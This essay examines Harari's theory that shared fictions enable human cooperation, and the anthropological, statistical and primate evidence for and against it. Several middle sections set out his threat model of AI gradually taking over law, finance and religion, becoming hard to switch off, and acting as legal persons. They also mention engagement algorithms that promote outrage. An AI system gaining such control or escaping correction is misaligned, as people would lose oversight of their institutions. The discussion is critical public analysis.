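# Yuval Noah Harari's theory of human cooperation and his warning about AI

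## What Harari claims about cooperation and about AI

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian who teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Sapiens*, which appeared in English in 2014, he begins his explanation of why humans rule the world by comparing how animals cooperate. Ants and bees cooperate in very large numbers, but rigidly. Bees cannot redesign their society when a new danger threatens the hive. Wolves and chimpanzees are far more flexible, but they cooperate only with individuals they know. A chimpanzee first has to find out whether another chimpanzee is kind or vicious. In *Why humans run the world*, Harari (2015) argues that only humans can cooperate both flexibly and with countless strangers.

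Harari compares humans and chimpanzees as groups. If he were alone on an island with a chimpanzee, he would bet on the chimpanzee to survive, but he argues that a thousand humans would beat a thousand chimpanzees because the chimpanzees could not organise themselves. A hundred thousand chimpanzees in Yankee Stadium would be chaos, though that many people can gather there for a ball game. He uses "cooperation" neutrally, since prisons and concentration camps also require large numbers of people to work together. Flexible large-scale cooperation, in this sense, means that very many individuals, most of them strangers, act together and can change how they organise themselves.

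### The argument of *Sapiens*

What makes such cooperation possible, Harari thinks, is an odd feature of human language. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Humans acquired a language rich enough for gossip, and gossip tells people whom they can trust. It holds a group together only up to about 150 members (a disputed estimate that goes by the name of Dunbar's number).
2. The same language let humans talk about things that do not exist. Farnam Street, a website of reading notes, quotes his example: a human can call the lion the guardian spirit of the tribe.
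3. When many people believe the same story of this kind, they obey the same rules.
4. People who obey the same rules can trust and help one another without ever having met. Two Catholics who are complete strangers can set off on a crusade together, in a passage that Eliason copied out in his notes on the book.
5. Networks of cooperating strangers overpower anything smaller. Some 70,000 years ago *Homo sapiens* was one of at least six human species, and none of them had much effect on the planet's ecology, according to Harari, in *The Sapiens Secret of Success*. It is now the only one left, and nothing else affects that ecology as much.

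Researchers can check Harari's claims about language and animal groups against evidence. His claim that shared belief leads to cooperation is an inference about causes. He observes that only humans have such stories and only humans cooperate flexibly in large numbers, and he concludes that the stories explain the cooperation.

His word for the stories is "fictions", which misleads easily. A shared fiction is anything that exists only because many people believe in it, such as a god, a nation, money or a company. It is not a lie, because the people who spread it usually believe it too. Harari does not mean the word as an insult either: in an essay that TED published, he ranks fiction among the most effective tools humans have. His more careful term is intersubjective reality. A mountain exists whether or not anyone believes in it, and a headache exists in one person's mind. A dollar's value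 exists between minds. It is real in its effects for as long as enough people accept it, so one doubter makes no difference to it and universal doubt would abolish it. (Some philosophers deny that institutions are fictions even in this sense.)

The best-known example in *Sapiens* is Peugeot, the French carmaker. In a passage that LitCharts, a study guide, reproduces, Harari argues that the company is separate from its cars, managers and shareholders. If somebody scrapped every Peugeot on the road, the company would carry on making new ones, and others could replace all of its managers and shareholders. Yet a judge could dissolve the company with one order while every factory and worker stayed in place. Peugeot exists in law, which treats it as something that can own property, pay taxes and be sued. This matters in practice because it allows limited liability. When a business was simply its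 owner, creditors could take the owner's house and savings to cover its debts. Once people agreed to treat the company as a separate being that owes its own debts, strangers could invest in it without risking everything they had.

Money works the same way on a larger scale. Nobody can eat or wear a banknote, but a shopkeeper will give a stranger bread for one because she expects the next person to accept it too. Talking to Edwards (2024) for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Harari called money "basically the only story that everybody believes". Even Osama bin Laden, who hated American religion and politics, had no objection to American dollars. Money loses its value if people stop believing in it, and Harari interprets the rise and fall of Bitcoin's price as changes in how much people trust the story behind it.

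Harari uses Peugeot and money to explain the size of human cooperation, and France in 1789 to explain its flexibility. In his telling, the French went almost overnight from believing that their king ruled by divine right to believing that sovereignty belonged to the people. The population, its genes and its farmland were the same as before, but the new story led to different laws and offices. Bees would need a genetic change to reorganize their society in a comparable way. Because humans can revise their society within a lifetime, Harari thinks that history, rather than biology, explains most of what they have done since they learned to tell such stories.

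### From stories to algorithms and documents

In *Homo Deus*, his next book, Harari asks who holds the highest authority in a society. He says that for most of history it was the gods, until humanist thinkers such as Rousseau persuaded people that it was their own feelings. In an essay excerpted in *#Dataism*, he argues that authority is now shifting to algorithms and big data, and that Silicon Valley supplies the story that justifies the shift. He calls this outlook Dataism. According to the definition from *Homo Deus* quoted in Miessler's *Some Thoughts on Dataism*, the universe consists of data flows, and a thing's value depends on what it contributes to processing them.

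Harari argues that "follow your feelings" is good advice only while nobody understands a person's feelings better than that person does. Once an algorithm predicts those feelings more accurately, people have a reason to hand authority to it, even if it feels nothing itself. The Sydney Review of Books' *A Big History of the Future* describes the future he imagines as one in which intelligent algorithms without consciousness dominate a large "useless class" of humans. He returns to both ideas, intelligence without consciousness and power that people give away voluntarily, in what he now says about AI.

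In *Nexus* (2024), Harari widens the theory from stories to information networks, in which people, documents and now computers are linked by the information that passes between them. Churches, armies and states are such networks. He told Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, that they face the same problem as a multicellular animal, which has to get billions of cells to work towards common ends by sending signals among them.

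Stories alone do not solve that problem. A national myth may persuade people to pay for an army, but somebody still has to record who has paid, and people remember stories much better than tax lists. Bureaucrats therefore keep written records. Documents also create intersubjective realities of their own, since a title deed can settle who owns a field whatever the neighbours remember. This gives power to whoever can find, read and interpret them. *AI futures* (2026), a discussion of *Nexus*, gives scripture as an example. A holy book can fix a religion's teaching so that distant followers go on believing the same things. But people disagree about what the book means, so authority passes to those whose interpretations are accepted.

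Harari also criticizes what he calls the naive view of information, the belief that more information leads to more truth. He gave Gardels three reasons for thinking the opposite. First, truth takes a lot of work to find. An honest account of why the Roman Republic fell requires years of studying Latin, Greek and archaeology, while anyone can make up a false one in an afternoon. Second, truth is complicated, and people like simple explanations. Third, it is often painful. In an open competition, the account that is simple, flattering and easy to produce will tend to win, unless a society pays for institutions such as universities, courts and newspapers to look for the truth and correct mistakes.

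A network still needs some truth. Nobody can build an atomic bomb while ignoring physics, but even a brilliant physicist cannot build one alone. She needs millions of miners, engineers and farmers, and a government needs an ideology to recruit them. The factual accuracy of that ideology matters much less than that of the physics. So a network needs both truth and order, and Harari thinks order usually comes first when the two conflict. In his examples, nuclear physicists in Iran take orders from experts in Shiite theology, and Soviet nuclear physicists took theirs from Communist ideologues.

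Harari describes computers as new members of the network. A clay tablet or a printing press carries a message between people, who decide what to do with it, but a computer can make that decision itself and pass the result directly to another computer. His first example is social media. Companies set their algorithms to keep users on the site for longer, and the algorithms promoted outrage because it had that effect, although no executive had asked for it. He holds such algorithms partly responsible for the violence in Myanmar, where Facebook was the main platform.

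### The argument about AI

Harari has made the AI argument many times, and the fullest recent version is his talk of 22 January 2026 at Davos, the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum. Laid out in premises, it looks like this:

1. AI is an agent, not a tool. (Empirical, once it is clear what "agent" means.)
2. Humans took over the world by means of words. (An inference from history: the conclusion of *Sapiens* in shorter form.)
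3. AI uses words better than humans do, or soon will. (Empirical, and partly a forecast.)
4. Law, finance and religion consist of words. (A claim about what institutions are.)
5. Therefore AI can take over law, finance and religion. (An inference from the other four.)

Harari uses "tool" to mean something that leaves the decision to its user. In the transcript published as *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (Digital Watch, 2026), he compares AI to a knife that decides for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, and that can also invent new kinds of knives. In *Yuval Noah Harari*, an El País interview with Jiménez Barca (2026), his example of AI's ability to invent was AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2016 with a style of play new to human experts. This is a good example of invention, although people had already fixed the game's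 rules and goal. Agency in this sense doesn't require an inner life. Harari told the Davos audience that AIs have neither a body nor a mind, and that there is no evidence at all that they feel anything.

At Davos, Harari argued that engineers can make weapons and soldiers can fire them, but to raise an army somebody must first persuade thousands of strangers to cooperate, and people do that by talking. Until a few years ago, he said, nothing on earth except humans could use words: "Chimpanzees couldn't, rivers couldn't, the sun couldn't." He had compared humans with chimpanzees in 2015 to explain why humans became the dominant species, and at Davos he used the comparison to present AI as the first nonhuman thing that can use words.

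Harari wavers a little on how good AI already is with words. He said that if thinking means putting words in order, AI now thinks better than many people. Later in the same session he told the moderator, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, that "at the present moment, we still think better". He expects AI to surpass him as an author but does not know whether it will take two years or ten. He tends to mix claims about AI today with claims about AI ten years from now, though the two need different evidence.

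Harari's claim about institutions in the Davos talk is more conditional than the headlines it produced. He says that if laws are only words, AI will take over the law, and he says the same of books and religion. His example is Judaism, which gives final authority to words in books and gives people authority because they have studied those words. No rabbi can read and remember every Jewish text, but an AI can, so a religion that gives authority to the best reader of its books will have to decide what to do when that reader is a machine. Harari allows that believers can say faith was always something beyond the text, such as love or compassion, in which case AI would take over only the part of religion that consists of words.

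AI could be better with words than people are without being in charge, and most of Harari's argument is about how the first would lead to the second. Tracey objected that people still watch sprinters although cars are faster, so perhaps they will go on valuing human authors. Harari answered with an investor who has two advisers, a human with a life story and an AI with no emotions and better advice, and asked which one the investor will follow. People may keep buying novels by humans out of sympathy, but they will not decide where to put their savings that way, and each investor who switches to the AI has a sensible reason to.

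If enough of them switch, AIs will begin to design the financial products as well, and Harari expects these to become too complicated for any human to follow. People would then be like horses, which can see one man give another shiny coins but cannot grasp that they have just been sold. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, suggested to him in August 2026 that people would lose all trust in such a system, as they did in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. He replied that trust might instead move to algorithms, according to the Russian translation in ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026). Money began as a way for strangers to trust each other. Many people who now distrust bankers trust the algorithms behind a cryptocurrency, and many who distrust editors get their news from a feed that an algorithm arranges.

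Harari says the danger comes from "the AI bureaucrats, not the Terminators". He told Gardels to imagine the best tax lawyer in America. Alone on the savannah, she would be weaker than any lion, but inside the American legal system she is stronger than all the lions together because she knows how to use it. AI may likewise be helpless outside human institutions but very powerful within them, and banks, armies and hospitals are already adopting it. Harari doubts that anyone could switch off the AI bureaucrats later, since that would mean shutting down every health service and army that had come to depend on them.

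Harari therefore asked the leaders at Davos whether their countries will recognise AIs as legal persons. A legal person is anything to which the law gives rights and duties, such as the right to own property or to sue. Companies have this status in many countries, as do some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India. Until now this has been a fiction in practice, because human executives or trustees decide when a company or a god goes to court. An AI could make that decision itself, and a company run by an AI would not need people to act for it, as Peugeot does. One government could also force the others to choose. If the United States let AIs run corporations, and these invented profitable financial devices that nobody else understood, every other country would have to admit these corporations or cut itself off from American finance. Harari thinks that in ten years it will be too late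 to choose. He points to social media, where bots have in effect behaved as persons for a decade, although no government decided that they should.

The strongest version of Harari's argument doesn't require AIs to be malicious or conscious. Shared fictions last only while people believe them, and people come to believe them through words. Until now, humans produced all of those words. If AIs come to produce most of them, and people follow the AIs because their advice is good, control over what a society believes and does can pass to AIs through a long series of choices that each looked reasonable to the person making it. Harari sometimes says that this *can* happen and sometimes that it *will*, but his premises, even if all true, support only the claim that it can.

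In interviews, Harari usually says that the outcome is still open. He told Minton Beddoes that AI would get the better of humans within ten years if development went on accelerating, but that in 2026 humans were still in control. He also said it is irresponsible of people like Elon Musk to call the result inevitable. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports from the same conversation that the world might have crossed some critical thresholds by 2028. On 5 October he appeared in London with the journalist and Nobel peace prize winner Maria Ressa. When she asked how much time was left, he answered that nobody has any idea.

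Ressa also asked whether AI development should stop or pause. According to the extract in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), Harari said he did not advocate this, because AI can do a great deal of good in medicine, transport and schools. He opposes the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and called that race unsafe and "almost religious". He argued that there is no known case, in history or in evolution, of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one; chickens, for example, do not control humans. This argument is different from the one about words. It applies to machines that do not exist yet, whereas the AI bureaucrats he described to Gardels were narrow systems that he called "idiots" outside their own field. If he is right about the bureaucrats, banning superintelligence would still leave most of the problem he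 described at Davos.

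## Objections from theory and from the historical record

Much of the published criticism of Harari concerns his accuracy. The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan checked parts of *Sapiens* with colleagues and called Harari a fraud about science in *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (Current Affairs, 2022). Harari writes, for instance, that chimpanzees fight together against cheetahs, though the two species do not live in the same parts of Africa. In *Homo Deus* he predicted that major epidemics would probably endanger humanity only if humans deliberately created them, and Covid arrived a few years later. Narayanan also cites Steven Gunn, who supervised Harari's doctorate at Oxford. Gunn supposes that Harari avoided expert scrutiny by asking questions so large that no expert could check his answers.

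In *A critique of Yuval Harari's popular-science writing* (2022), published by Why Evolution Is True, a biologist went through Narayanan's list of errors and found most of them inconsequential. He preferred the word "careless" to "fraud", though he admitted that he had not read Harari's books. Harari wrote that all apes and monkeys have vocal languages. Narayanan, who spent a decade studying marmoset calls, replied that only humans have language in the strict sense, a system of symbols that refer to one another as well as to the world. This correction helps Harari, because his theory depends on that difference. He could correct all of these mistakes and keep the theory, but other critics attack the theory itself.

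### Myths and agreed rules

In *A Response to Yuval Harari's 'Sapiens'* (New English Review, 2017), the anthropologist C. R. Hallpike accuses Harari of confusing beliefs with conventions. People come to believe in ghosts through their experience and habits of thought, not by deciding to. Conventions, in his sense, are rules that people adopt deliberately because they are useful, such as driving on the left in Britain or limited liability, the legal rule behind Peugeot. Harari compares the lawyers who register a company to sorcerers casting spells, and Hallpike thinks the comparison hides almost everything that matters about companies.

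The difference shows when people realise that humans made the thing up. A villager who concludes that there is no guardian spirit loses her reason for obeying it. But a driver in Britain who knows that the country could just as well have chosen the right-hand side still keeps to the left, because oncoming drivers do. Similarly, Peugeot's bankers know that lawyers created the company, but they still cannot seize a shareholder's house, because a court would stop them.

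Hallpike's definition is too narrow, since many conventions, such as the meaning of the English word "dog", arose without anybody deciding on them. But the distinction still holds if the definition doesn't require a decision. A convention lasts because each person expects the others to follow it, and nobody has to believe anything false.

Hallpike also objects to Harari's test for what counts as fiction. In *Sapiens*, Harari introduces fictions as things that nobody has ever seen, touched or smelled. By that test, zero and the negative numbers are fictions, and so is all the physics that depends on them. Nobody has seen the office of Prime Minister either, only the people who hold it, and explaining the office to a stranger means explaining parliament, the cabinet and the rule of law. Hallpike concludes that Harari has mistaken "immaterial" for "unreal".

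The philosopher Roger Scruton made a similar point in City Journal's *The Turing Machine Speaks* (2019). He asked how a company, if it is a fiction, differs from Mr Pickwick, and why it can appear in court when a character from Dickens cannot. Philosophers have offered several answers. John Searle thinks companies consist of rights and duties, which people create by making promises and trusting one another to keep them. For Edmund Husserl, laws and institutions belong to a shared everyday world that is objective even though the sciences cannot describe it in their own terms. Followers of Hegel go further and hold that a company is as real as a person. On all these views, the things Harari calls intersubjective might also be objectively real.

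Harari can accept most of this. Scruton himself quotes Harari's point that the dollar survives if one person stops believing in it, and the same is true of any convention. EcoDevoEvo's *Sapiens, pages 25-32* (2026), part of a blog's page-by-page reading of the book, takes "fictions" just as broadly. The blogger's example is a five-year-old who refused to have pancakes, his favourite food, for dinner because pancakes are for breakfast. The boy did not have to believe in any god or spirit to follow this rule.

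Read this way, Harari's thesis is that humans cooperate in large numbers because they can share rules and roles that exist only as long as people generally accept them. That is much easier to defend, but also less surprising. Hallpike thinks it merely restates the obvious fact that a culture consists of shared ideas, and he has a point. Strangers who cooperate must be following some common rules, so if every common rule counts as a shared fiction, no large society could be evidence against the theory.

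Two of Harari's substantial claims survive these objections. The first is that institutions depend on acceptance, so they can change as fast as acceptance changes, as they did in France in 1789. The second, which researchers can test, is that other animals cannot build institutions. But the objections undermine the special place he gives to storytelling. To get drivers to switch to the right-hand side of the road, for example, a government needs more than a good story. It has to name a day on which everyone will switch, and drivers have to trust that the others will.

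This also weakens Harari's premise that law and finance consist of words. On Hallpike's account, they also consist of people's expectations about what courts, police and others will do. An AI that drafted better contracts than any lawyer would still need those people to act on them.

### The free-rider problem

In *Harari vs. Henrich*, the philosopher Joseph Heath complains that most of Harari's critics quibble over details when his whole account of human evolution is backwards. Heath lists four traits that set humans apart: superior intelligence, grammatical language, cooperation among large numbers of unrelated people, and a culture that accumulates improvements over generations. The human lineage is too young for all four to have evolved separately, so theorists look for one small change in an ape's abilities that could have led to the rest, and argue about which trait came first.

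Harari starts with intelligence, followed by language, cooperation and culture. Joseph Henrich, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard who builds on the work of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, puts these in the reverse order, starting with culture and ending with intelligence.

Heath objects to each step in Harari's sequence. Large brains use a great deal of energy and make childbirth dangerous, and it is hard to see what benefit outweighed these drawbacks for an animal that needed only fire and a few stone tools. Harari attributes language to a chance mutation, but the first person to have it would have had nobody to talk to. Speaking also takes little effort, so among animals that do not cooperate, a listener has no reason to believe a speaker and would learn nothing more from a richer language.

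The hardest step is from language to cooperation, because of the free-rider problem, in which each member of a group gains by letting the others contribute. Suppose ten people have 10 coins each and can put them into a common pot. Someone then triples the pot and shares it equally among all ten, including those who gave nothing. If everybody gives 10, each person ends up with 30. But whatever the others do, a person who gives 10 gets only 3 back from her own gift and so loses 7. If the other nine give and she does not, she finishes with 37 coins and they have 27 each. If all ten reason like this, nobody gives and everyone is left with 10. Greater intelligence does not solve the problem, since a cleverer person will see sooner that she gains by holding back.

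Harari has two answers, gossip and gods. Suppose the ten believe that a god punishes anyone who holds back, and they fear the punishment more than losing 7 coins. Believers will then give, but someone who only pretends to believe can say the same prayers, hold back when nobody is looking, and keep the 7. The story works only on people who really believe it, and Harari still has to explain why they would. Gossip has the same weakness. Warning the others about a cheat takes time and may start a quarrel, while everyone benefits from the warning even if they didn't help spread it. Gossip is therefore another contribution to a common pot, which each person would rather leave to somebody else.

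Harari could reply that people do not choose their gods by working out what they stand to gain. Children take on the beliefs of those around them and usually hold them sincerely. I think this is the right reply, but it relies on Henrich's argument, because it explains shared stories by a habit of copying that must have existed before them.

Human infants copy what other people do even when they cannot see the point of it, whereas chimpanzees tend to take the general idea and work out their own method. On Henrich's theory, this habit of copying was the original change. It let techniques grow more complicated than any one person could have invented, because the next generation could copy them without understanding them. Children also copy people other than their parents, including successful people and the majority of their peers.

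Copying the majority matters most for cooperation. If nearly everybody gives to the pot in one village of ten and hardly anybody does in another, children who copy the majority will grow up giving in the first village and holding back in the second, even though each would gain 7 coins by holding back. The first village makes up to 300 coins a round and the second little more than 100. If the two compete, the richer village is more likely to win, and its customs spread. Competition of this kind is a weak force in biological evolution, but Heath explains that it becomes a strong one in cultural evolution because copying keeps the members of each group alike.

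The coin example also shows where the explanation could fail. Copying the majority preserves free-riding just as well as it preserves giving, so competition between groups has to select for giving. In a village of givers, people who copy the most successful person will copy the free rider, who has 37 coins. Cooperation spreads only if conformity and competition between groups together outweigh this tendency to copy successful free riders.

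The later steps in Henrich's sequence are easier to explain. Once customs had become cooperative, very aggressive men had fewer chances to reproduce, and over time humans became tamer by nature. Listeners then had some reason to believe speakers, so language could develop. As culture grew, there was more worth learning, and the benefits of larger brains began to outweigh their drawbacks. Heath admits that each of these claims is open to serious question. "None of this is settled science," he writes, and he calls his subtitle's reference to what science actually says an exaggeration.

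Heath's objection is narrower than it first seems. The order in which the four traits evolved is a question about the distant past, but Harari's main claim is about how groups grew from about 150 people to millions, long after humans could copy, cooperate and talk. Someone could accept Henrich's whole theory and still think that shared gods and laws made states possible. The free-rider problem, though, gets worse as groups grow. If a thousand people share the pot, a giver gets back only 0.03 of a coin from the 10 she puts in. Stories about gods and nations may help at that scale, but Harari needs something besides the stories to explain why people believe and act on them.

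### Kingdoms, cities and gods

Harari claims in *Sapiens* that societies could not grow past a certain size until they had writing to keep track of taxes. Hallpike answers that sub-Saharan Africa had many kingdoms, and even empires, without writing. One of these, the kingdom of the Baganda, had around two million people. When the palace ran low on supplies, the king sent messengers to ask each senior chief for a fixed number of cattle. Lesser chiefs owed goats and hoes, and peasants owed cowry shells and bark cloth. The messengers worked out the amounts with the district chiefs' subordinates, who were supposed to know how many men they had under them.

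Nobody at the capital needed a list of two million taxpayers, because each official had to remember only his own small part of the kingdom. Such a state also had few expenses. It had no money economy, and the king spent mainly on his court and gifts. Hallpike grants that writing was very useful to early states and eventually indispensable. So Harari is right that documents make a richer kind of government possible, but wrong that large kingdoms collapsed without them. This also weakens the argument about documents in *Nexus*.

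Hallpike's own account of kingship is more favourable to Harari's main thesis. He says that early kings always based their legitimacy on descent and religion, and that people credited clan heads with a mystical power to bless their dependants. Those are shared fictions in Harari's sense. But leaders also had to offer something people wanted, such as land or protection, because they could not force anybody to follow them. Belief and material benefit worked together, and the African cases do not show how much each contributed.

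*The Dawn of Everything* (2021), by the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, challenges a different assumption, that large societies need rulers. John Braithwaite's review of the book, *Institutions and the New History of Humanity* (2022), highlights the example of Teotihuacan, near modern Mexico City, which had about 100,000 inhabitants and perhaps a million more people in the surrounding valley. Around the year 300, somebody desecrated its largest temple, apparently in an uprising. The inhabitants then stopped building monuments and built good housing for much of the city, and wealth became more equal. Graeber and Wengrow suggest that they had invented social housing. This account of their political motives is a guess, although the buildings are solid evidence of how people lived.

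Their other cases include the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of Native American nations in what is now upstate New York. The nations united under a Great Law of Peace, perhaps as early as 1142, and recorded it on belts of shell beads. Councils of women could veto a decision to go to war. Braithwaite concludes from the book that societies can grow without becoming hierarchical. He is less drawn to its anarchist sympathies, and argues that such communities survive only if enforceable law keeps armies away.

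These cases count against the claim in *Sapiens* that large societies come with an imagined ranking of superiors, commoners and slaves, but they fit the rest of Harari's theory rather well. A confederacy held together by an agreed law and regular ceremonies is an example of flexible large-scale cooperation, and people who abandon one political order for another are revising their institutions.

Researchers have tried to measure the effect of one kind of shared fiction, religious belief, on the growth of societies. The Big Gods hypothesis, associated with the psychologist Ara Norenzayan, holds that belief in moralising gods, who punish people for wronging one another, helped societies grow by discouraging free riders. Heath regards Harari's account of religion as a version of this hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, belief in moralising gods should appear before societies become large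 and complex, or at least speed up their growth.

*Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2019) reported the opposite. The team used Seshat, a databank of world history, to code 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years, and combined 51 measures, such as population and levels of government, into a single score for complexity. Only 12 regions had data from both before and after the first record of moralising gods. In those regions, complexity had grown more than five times faster before the gods appeared than after. The gods tended to appear once a society had reached about a million people. Regular, standardised rituals appeared an average of 1,100 years before the gods, which led the team to suggest that how people worshipped mattered more to the growth of societies than which gods they worshipped.

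The result depended on how the team treated missing data. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that 490 of the 801 observations on moralising gods (61 per cent) were blank. The original team had counted every blank as a society without such gods and had not mentioned this when describing its methods. For the 12 regions, the databank held only one recorded absence of moralising gods before their first appearance. Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues (2020) dispute even that one in *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*.

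The blanks in the data were not random, because a belief usually leaves no trace without writing, whereas a large building does. In Hawaii, the first recorded moralising gods date from the arrival of Europeans who could write about them, though Hawaiians had very probably believed in such gods long before. Beheim and colleagues moved each first appearance back by a century, the smallest step the data allow, and the result reversed, with complexity growing almost twice as fast after the gods appeared as before. They also dropped the blanks and estimated from the remaining observations that the gods appeared about 958 years before they were first recorded. Norenzayan and Henrich were among the critics, so neither side was neutral about the hypothesis.

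Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the study in 2021 but maintained that their conclusion was right. According to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, their corrected analysis again placed the largest rises in complexity before moralising gods. In a broader test, *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (2021), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues had experts review the religious data and added measures of warfare, farming and animal husbandry. They concluded that warfare, together with the resources to sustain it, had driven both complexity and moralising religion. On this account, the two rise together because they share causes, and neither directly produces the other.

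The new data still rest on much inference. *Big Gods and big science* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) answers critics who said that "inferred absent" was the old mistake under another name. It cites 210 pages of historical narrative behind the team's decisions, and cases that the team left as unknown. Of the older religions that grew up within a single culture, the team's experts judged that nine had no moralising punishment, 16 had a limited amount and two had a lot. Four more were too obscure or disputed to classify. For the Paris Basin between 3200 and 27 BCE, the team inferred that morality was not religion's main concern, because it was not in any known European polytheism before Christianity. The inference is reasonable, but it covers three thousand years, many of them without written evidence.

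Better dates alone would not settle the question of causes. The team's method uses conditions in one century to predict complexity in a later one. Religion may be a cause if it improves the prediction after accounting for warfare and farming, and probably was not an important one if it adds nothing. This is more informative than a simple correlation, but it can mislead when the dates are wrong or an unmeasured factor drives the whole process. Turchin and colleagues name trade and the growth of cities among the possible causes they have yet to test. Their critics built a simulation to argue that the method cannot identify causes at all, and the team replied that the simulation made unrealistic assumptions. For now, the reanalysis is evidence against moralising gods as a main driver of large societies, but does not rule them out.

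The Seshat study is much weaker evidence against Harari, because his shared fictions include ancestors, kings, laws and money as well as gods who punish theft. In all 30 regions of the original study, people believed in supernatural beings and tried to appease them through ritual. Seshat therefore contains no large society without shared fictions to compare with the others, and coding the data better would not add one. Researchers who want that comparison have to look outside human history, beginning with other apes.

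## What studies of apes and people show

In comparing humans with chimpanzees, Harari claims that other apes cannot cooperate flexibly with strangers and that humans can because they share fictions. These claims need separate evidence, because even if he is right about apes, something other than shared fictions could explain human cooperation.

### Chimpanzees and children

In 2011 and 2012 the primatologist Malini Suchak and her colleagues put a food apparatus beside the outdoor enclosure of 11 chimpanzees at the Yerkes research centre in Georgia. One or two animals had to remove a barrier so that another could pull in a tray, according to *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads*, a later paper about a similar test on parrots. The chimpanzees chose their own partners and could also push others aside or steal their food. The task took two animals in half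 of the 94 hour-long sessions and three in the rest.

Emory University's *Chimpanzees choose cooperation over competition* (2016) reports that chimpanzees cooperated more than 3,500 times, about five times as often as they competed. *Ape duos and trios* (Suchak, Eppley and colleagues, 2014) points out that they had no training beforehand. Some chimpanzees protested against free riders, some refused to work near them, and on 14 occasions a dominant chimpanzee stepped in to help another animal. *How chimpanzees cooperate in a competitive world* concludes that humans share the roots of their cooperation with other primates.

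In *How chimpanzees cooperate*, a reply published later in 2016, Schmidt and Tomasello objected that the design had removed most of what usually makes chimpanzee cooperation fail. No chimpanzee could get the food alone. The food also arrived in separate portions, so a dominant chimpanzee could not easily take it all. In earlier experiments, cooperation broke down when partners had to divide a single pile. More than half of the attempts to take undeserved food succeeded. The 14 interventions came to less than a tenth of such incidents, and the animal that intervened may simply have wanted the food.

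The psychologist Michael Tomasello has spent years comparing chimpanzees with young children. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees opened a door to let in a partner they needed, and used past experience to pick the more effective of two partners. But when they could get the same food by pulling alone or with a partner, they chose each equally often, while children preferred to work together. Schmidt and Tomasello take such results to mean that chimpanzees would rather work alone, though an even split looks more like indifference.

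The two sides disagree about fairness and motives, but neither disputes that chimpanzees can organise a joint task and change partners. Suchak's experiment is weak evidence of how chimpanzees cooperate with strangers, because her 11 animals belonged to a well-established group. A newly formed group of 15 had lower success rates on the same task, but still did remarkably well.

### The split at Ngogo

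The best recent evidence on wild chimpanzees comes from Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, where about 200 of them lived as one community, the largest known. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on 30 years of observations to describe how the community split in two. For the first two decades the chimpanzees had two loose clusters, Western and Central, whose members mixed, mated and defended the same territory. On 24 June 2015 a Western party heard Central chimpanzees nearby, went quiet and ran away, and the Central chimpanzees chased them. Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* reports that nobody had seen anything like this at Ngogo before.

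By 2018 there were two separate groups, a Western one of 83 chimpanzees and a Central one of 107. Over the next seven years the Western group made 24 attacks and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Another 14 Central males disappeared without showing signs of illness.

Aaron Sandel, who led the study, suspects several causes, including the size of the community, competition for food and mates, and changes of alpha male. Disease had also killed several adults who had linked the two clusters. If those deaths mattered as much as he thinks, the Ngogo case supports Harari's theory, because the community depended on particular animals whose friendships no others could take over, whereas a newcomer can fill a manager's role at Peugeot.

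The killings fit his theory less well. Chimpanzees that had "lived, fed, groomed and patrolled together for years" became targets because they now belonged to the other group, according to the study quoted in Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026). No flag, religion or language marked the two sides. In UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026), Sandel suggests that ethnic and religious differences may also matter less in human wars than the breakdown of personal relationships. A single split among chimpanzees is weak evidence for that, because the Ngogo attackers had grown up with their victims, whereas soldiers kill strangers on the orders of other strangers.

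Chimpanzees cooperate against outsiders and benefit from it. In *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) found that Ngogo females had more young, and more of the infants survived, after the males killed members of neighbouring groups and expanded their territory. Bonobos are more interesting than chimpanzees as an example of cooperation with outsiders.

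### Bonobos across group boundaries

Humans are as closely related to bonobos as to chimpanzees. Samuni and Surbeck, in *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (2023), followed 31 adult bonobos from two communities, Ekalakala and Kokoalongo, in a reserve in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Moya (2023) counts 95 meetings between the communities over two years, and some lasted for weeks.

Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups* reports that 10 per cent of more than 3,700 grooming interactions were between members of different communities, as were 15 per cent of alliances against a third bonobo and 6 per cent of instances of food sharing. Bonobos that cooperated most within their own community also tended to cooperate with members of the other one, and to do so with partners who were similarly cooperative. Immediate reciprocity doesn't seem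 to explain this, since only 14 per cent of those that shared food with a member of the other community got food back from that partner during the study.

These findings weaken any absolute contrast between humans and other apes. Unrelated bonobos helped members of another community without any law, money or religion, and Samuni and Surbeck conclude that such cooperation can emerge without social norms or strong cultural tendencies. The psychologist Shinya Yamamoto told Science News that culture may still play a part, because some bonobos could have learned over generations to be sociable. Two communities are too few to settle whether it does. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* cites a review that documented friendly or tolerant meetings between groups in 68 primate species.

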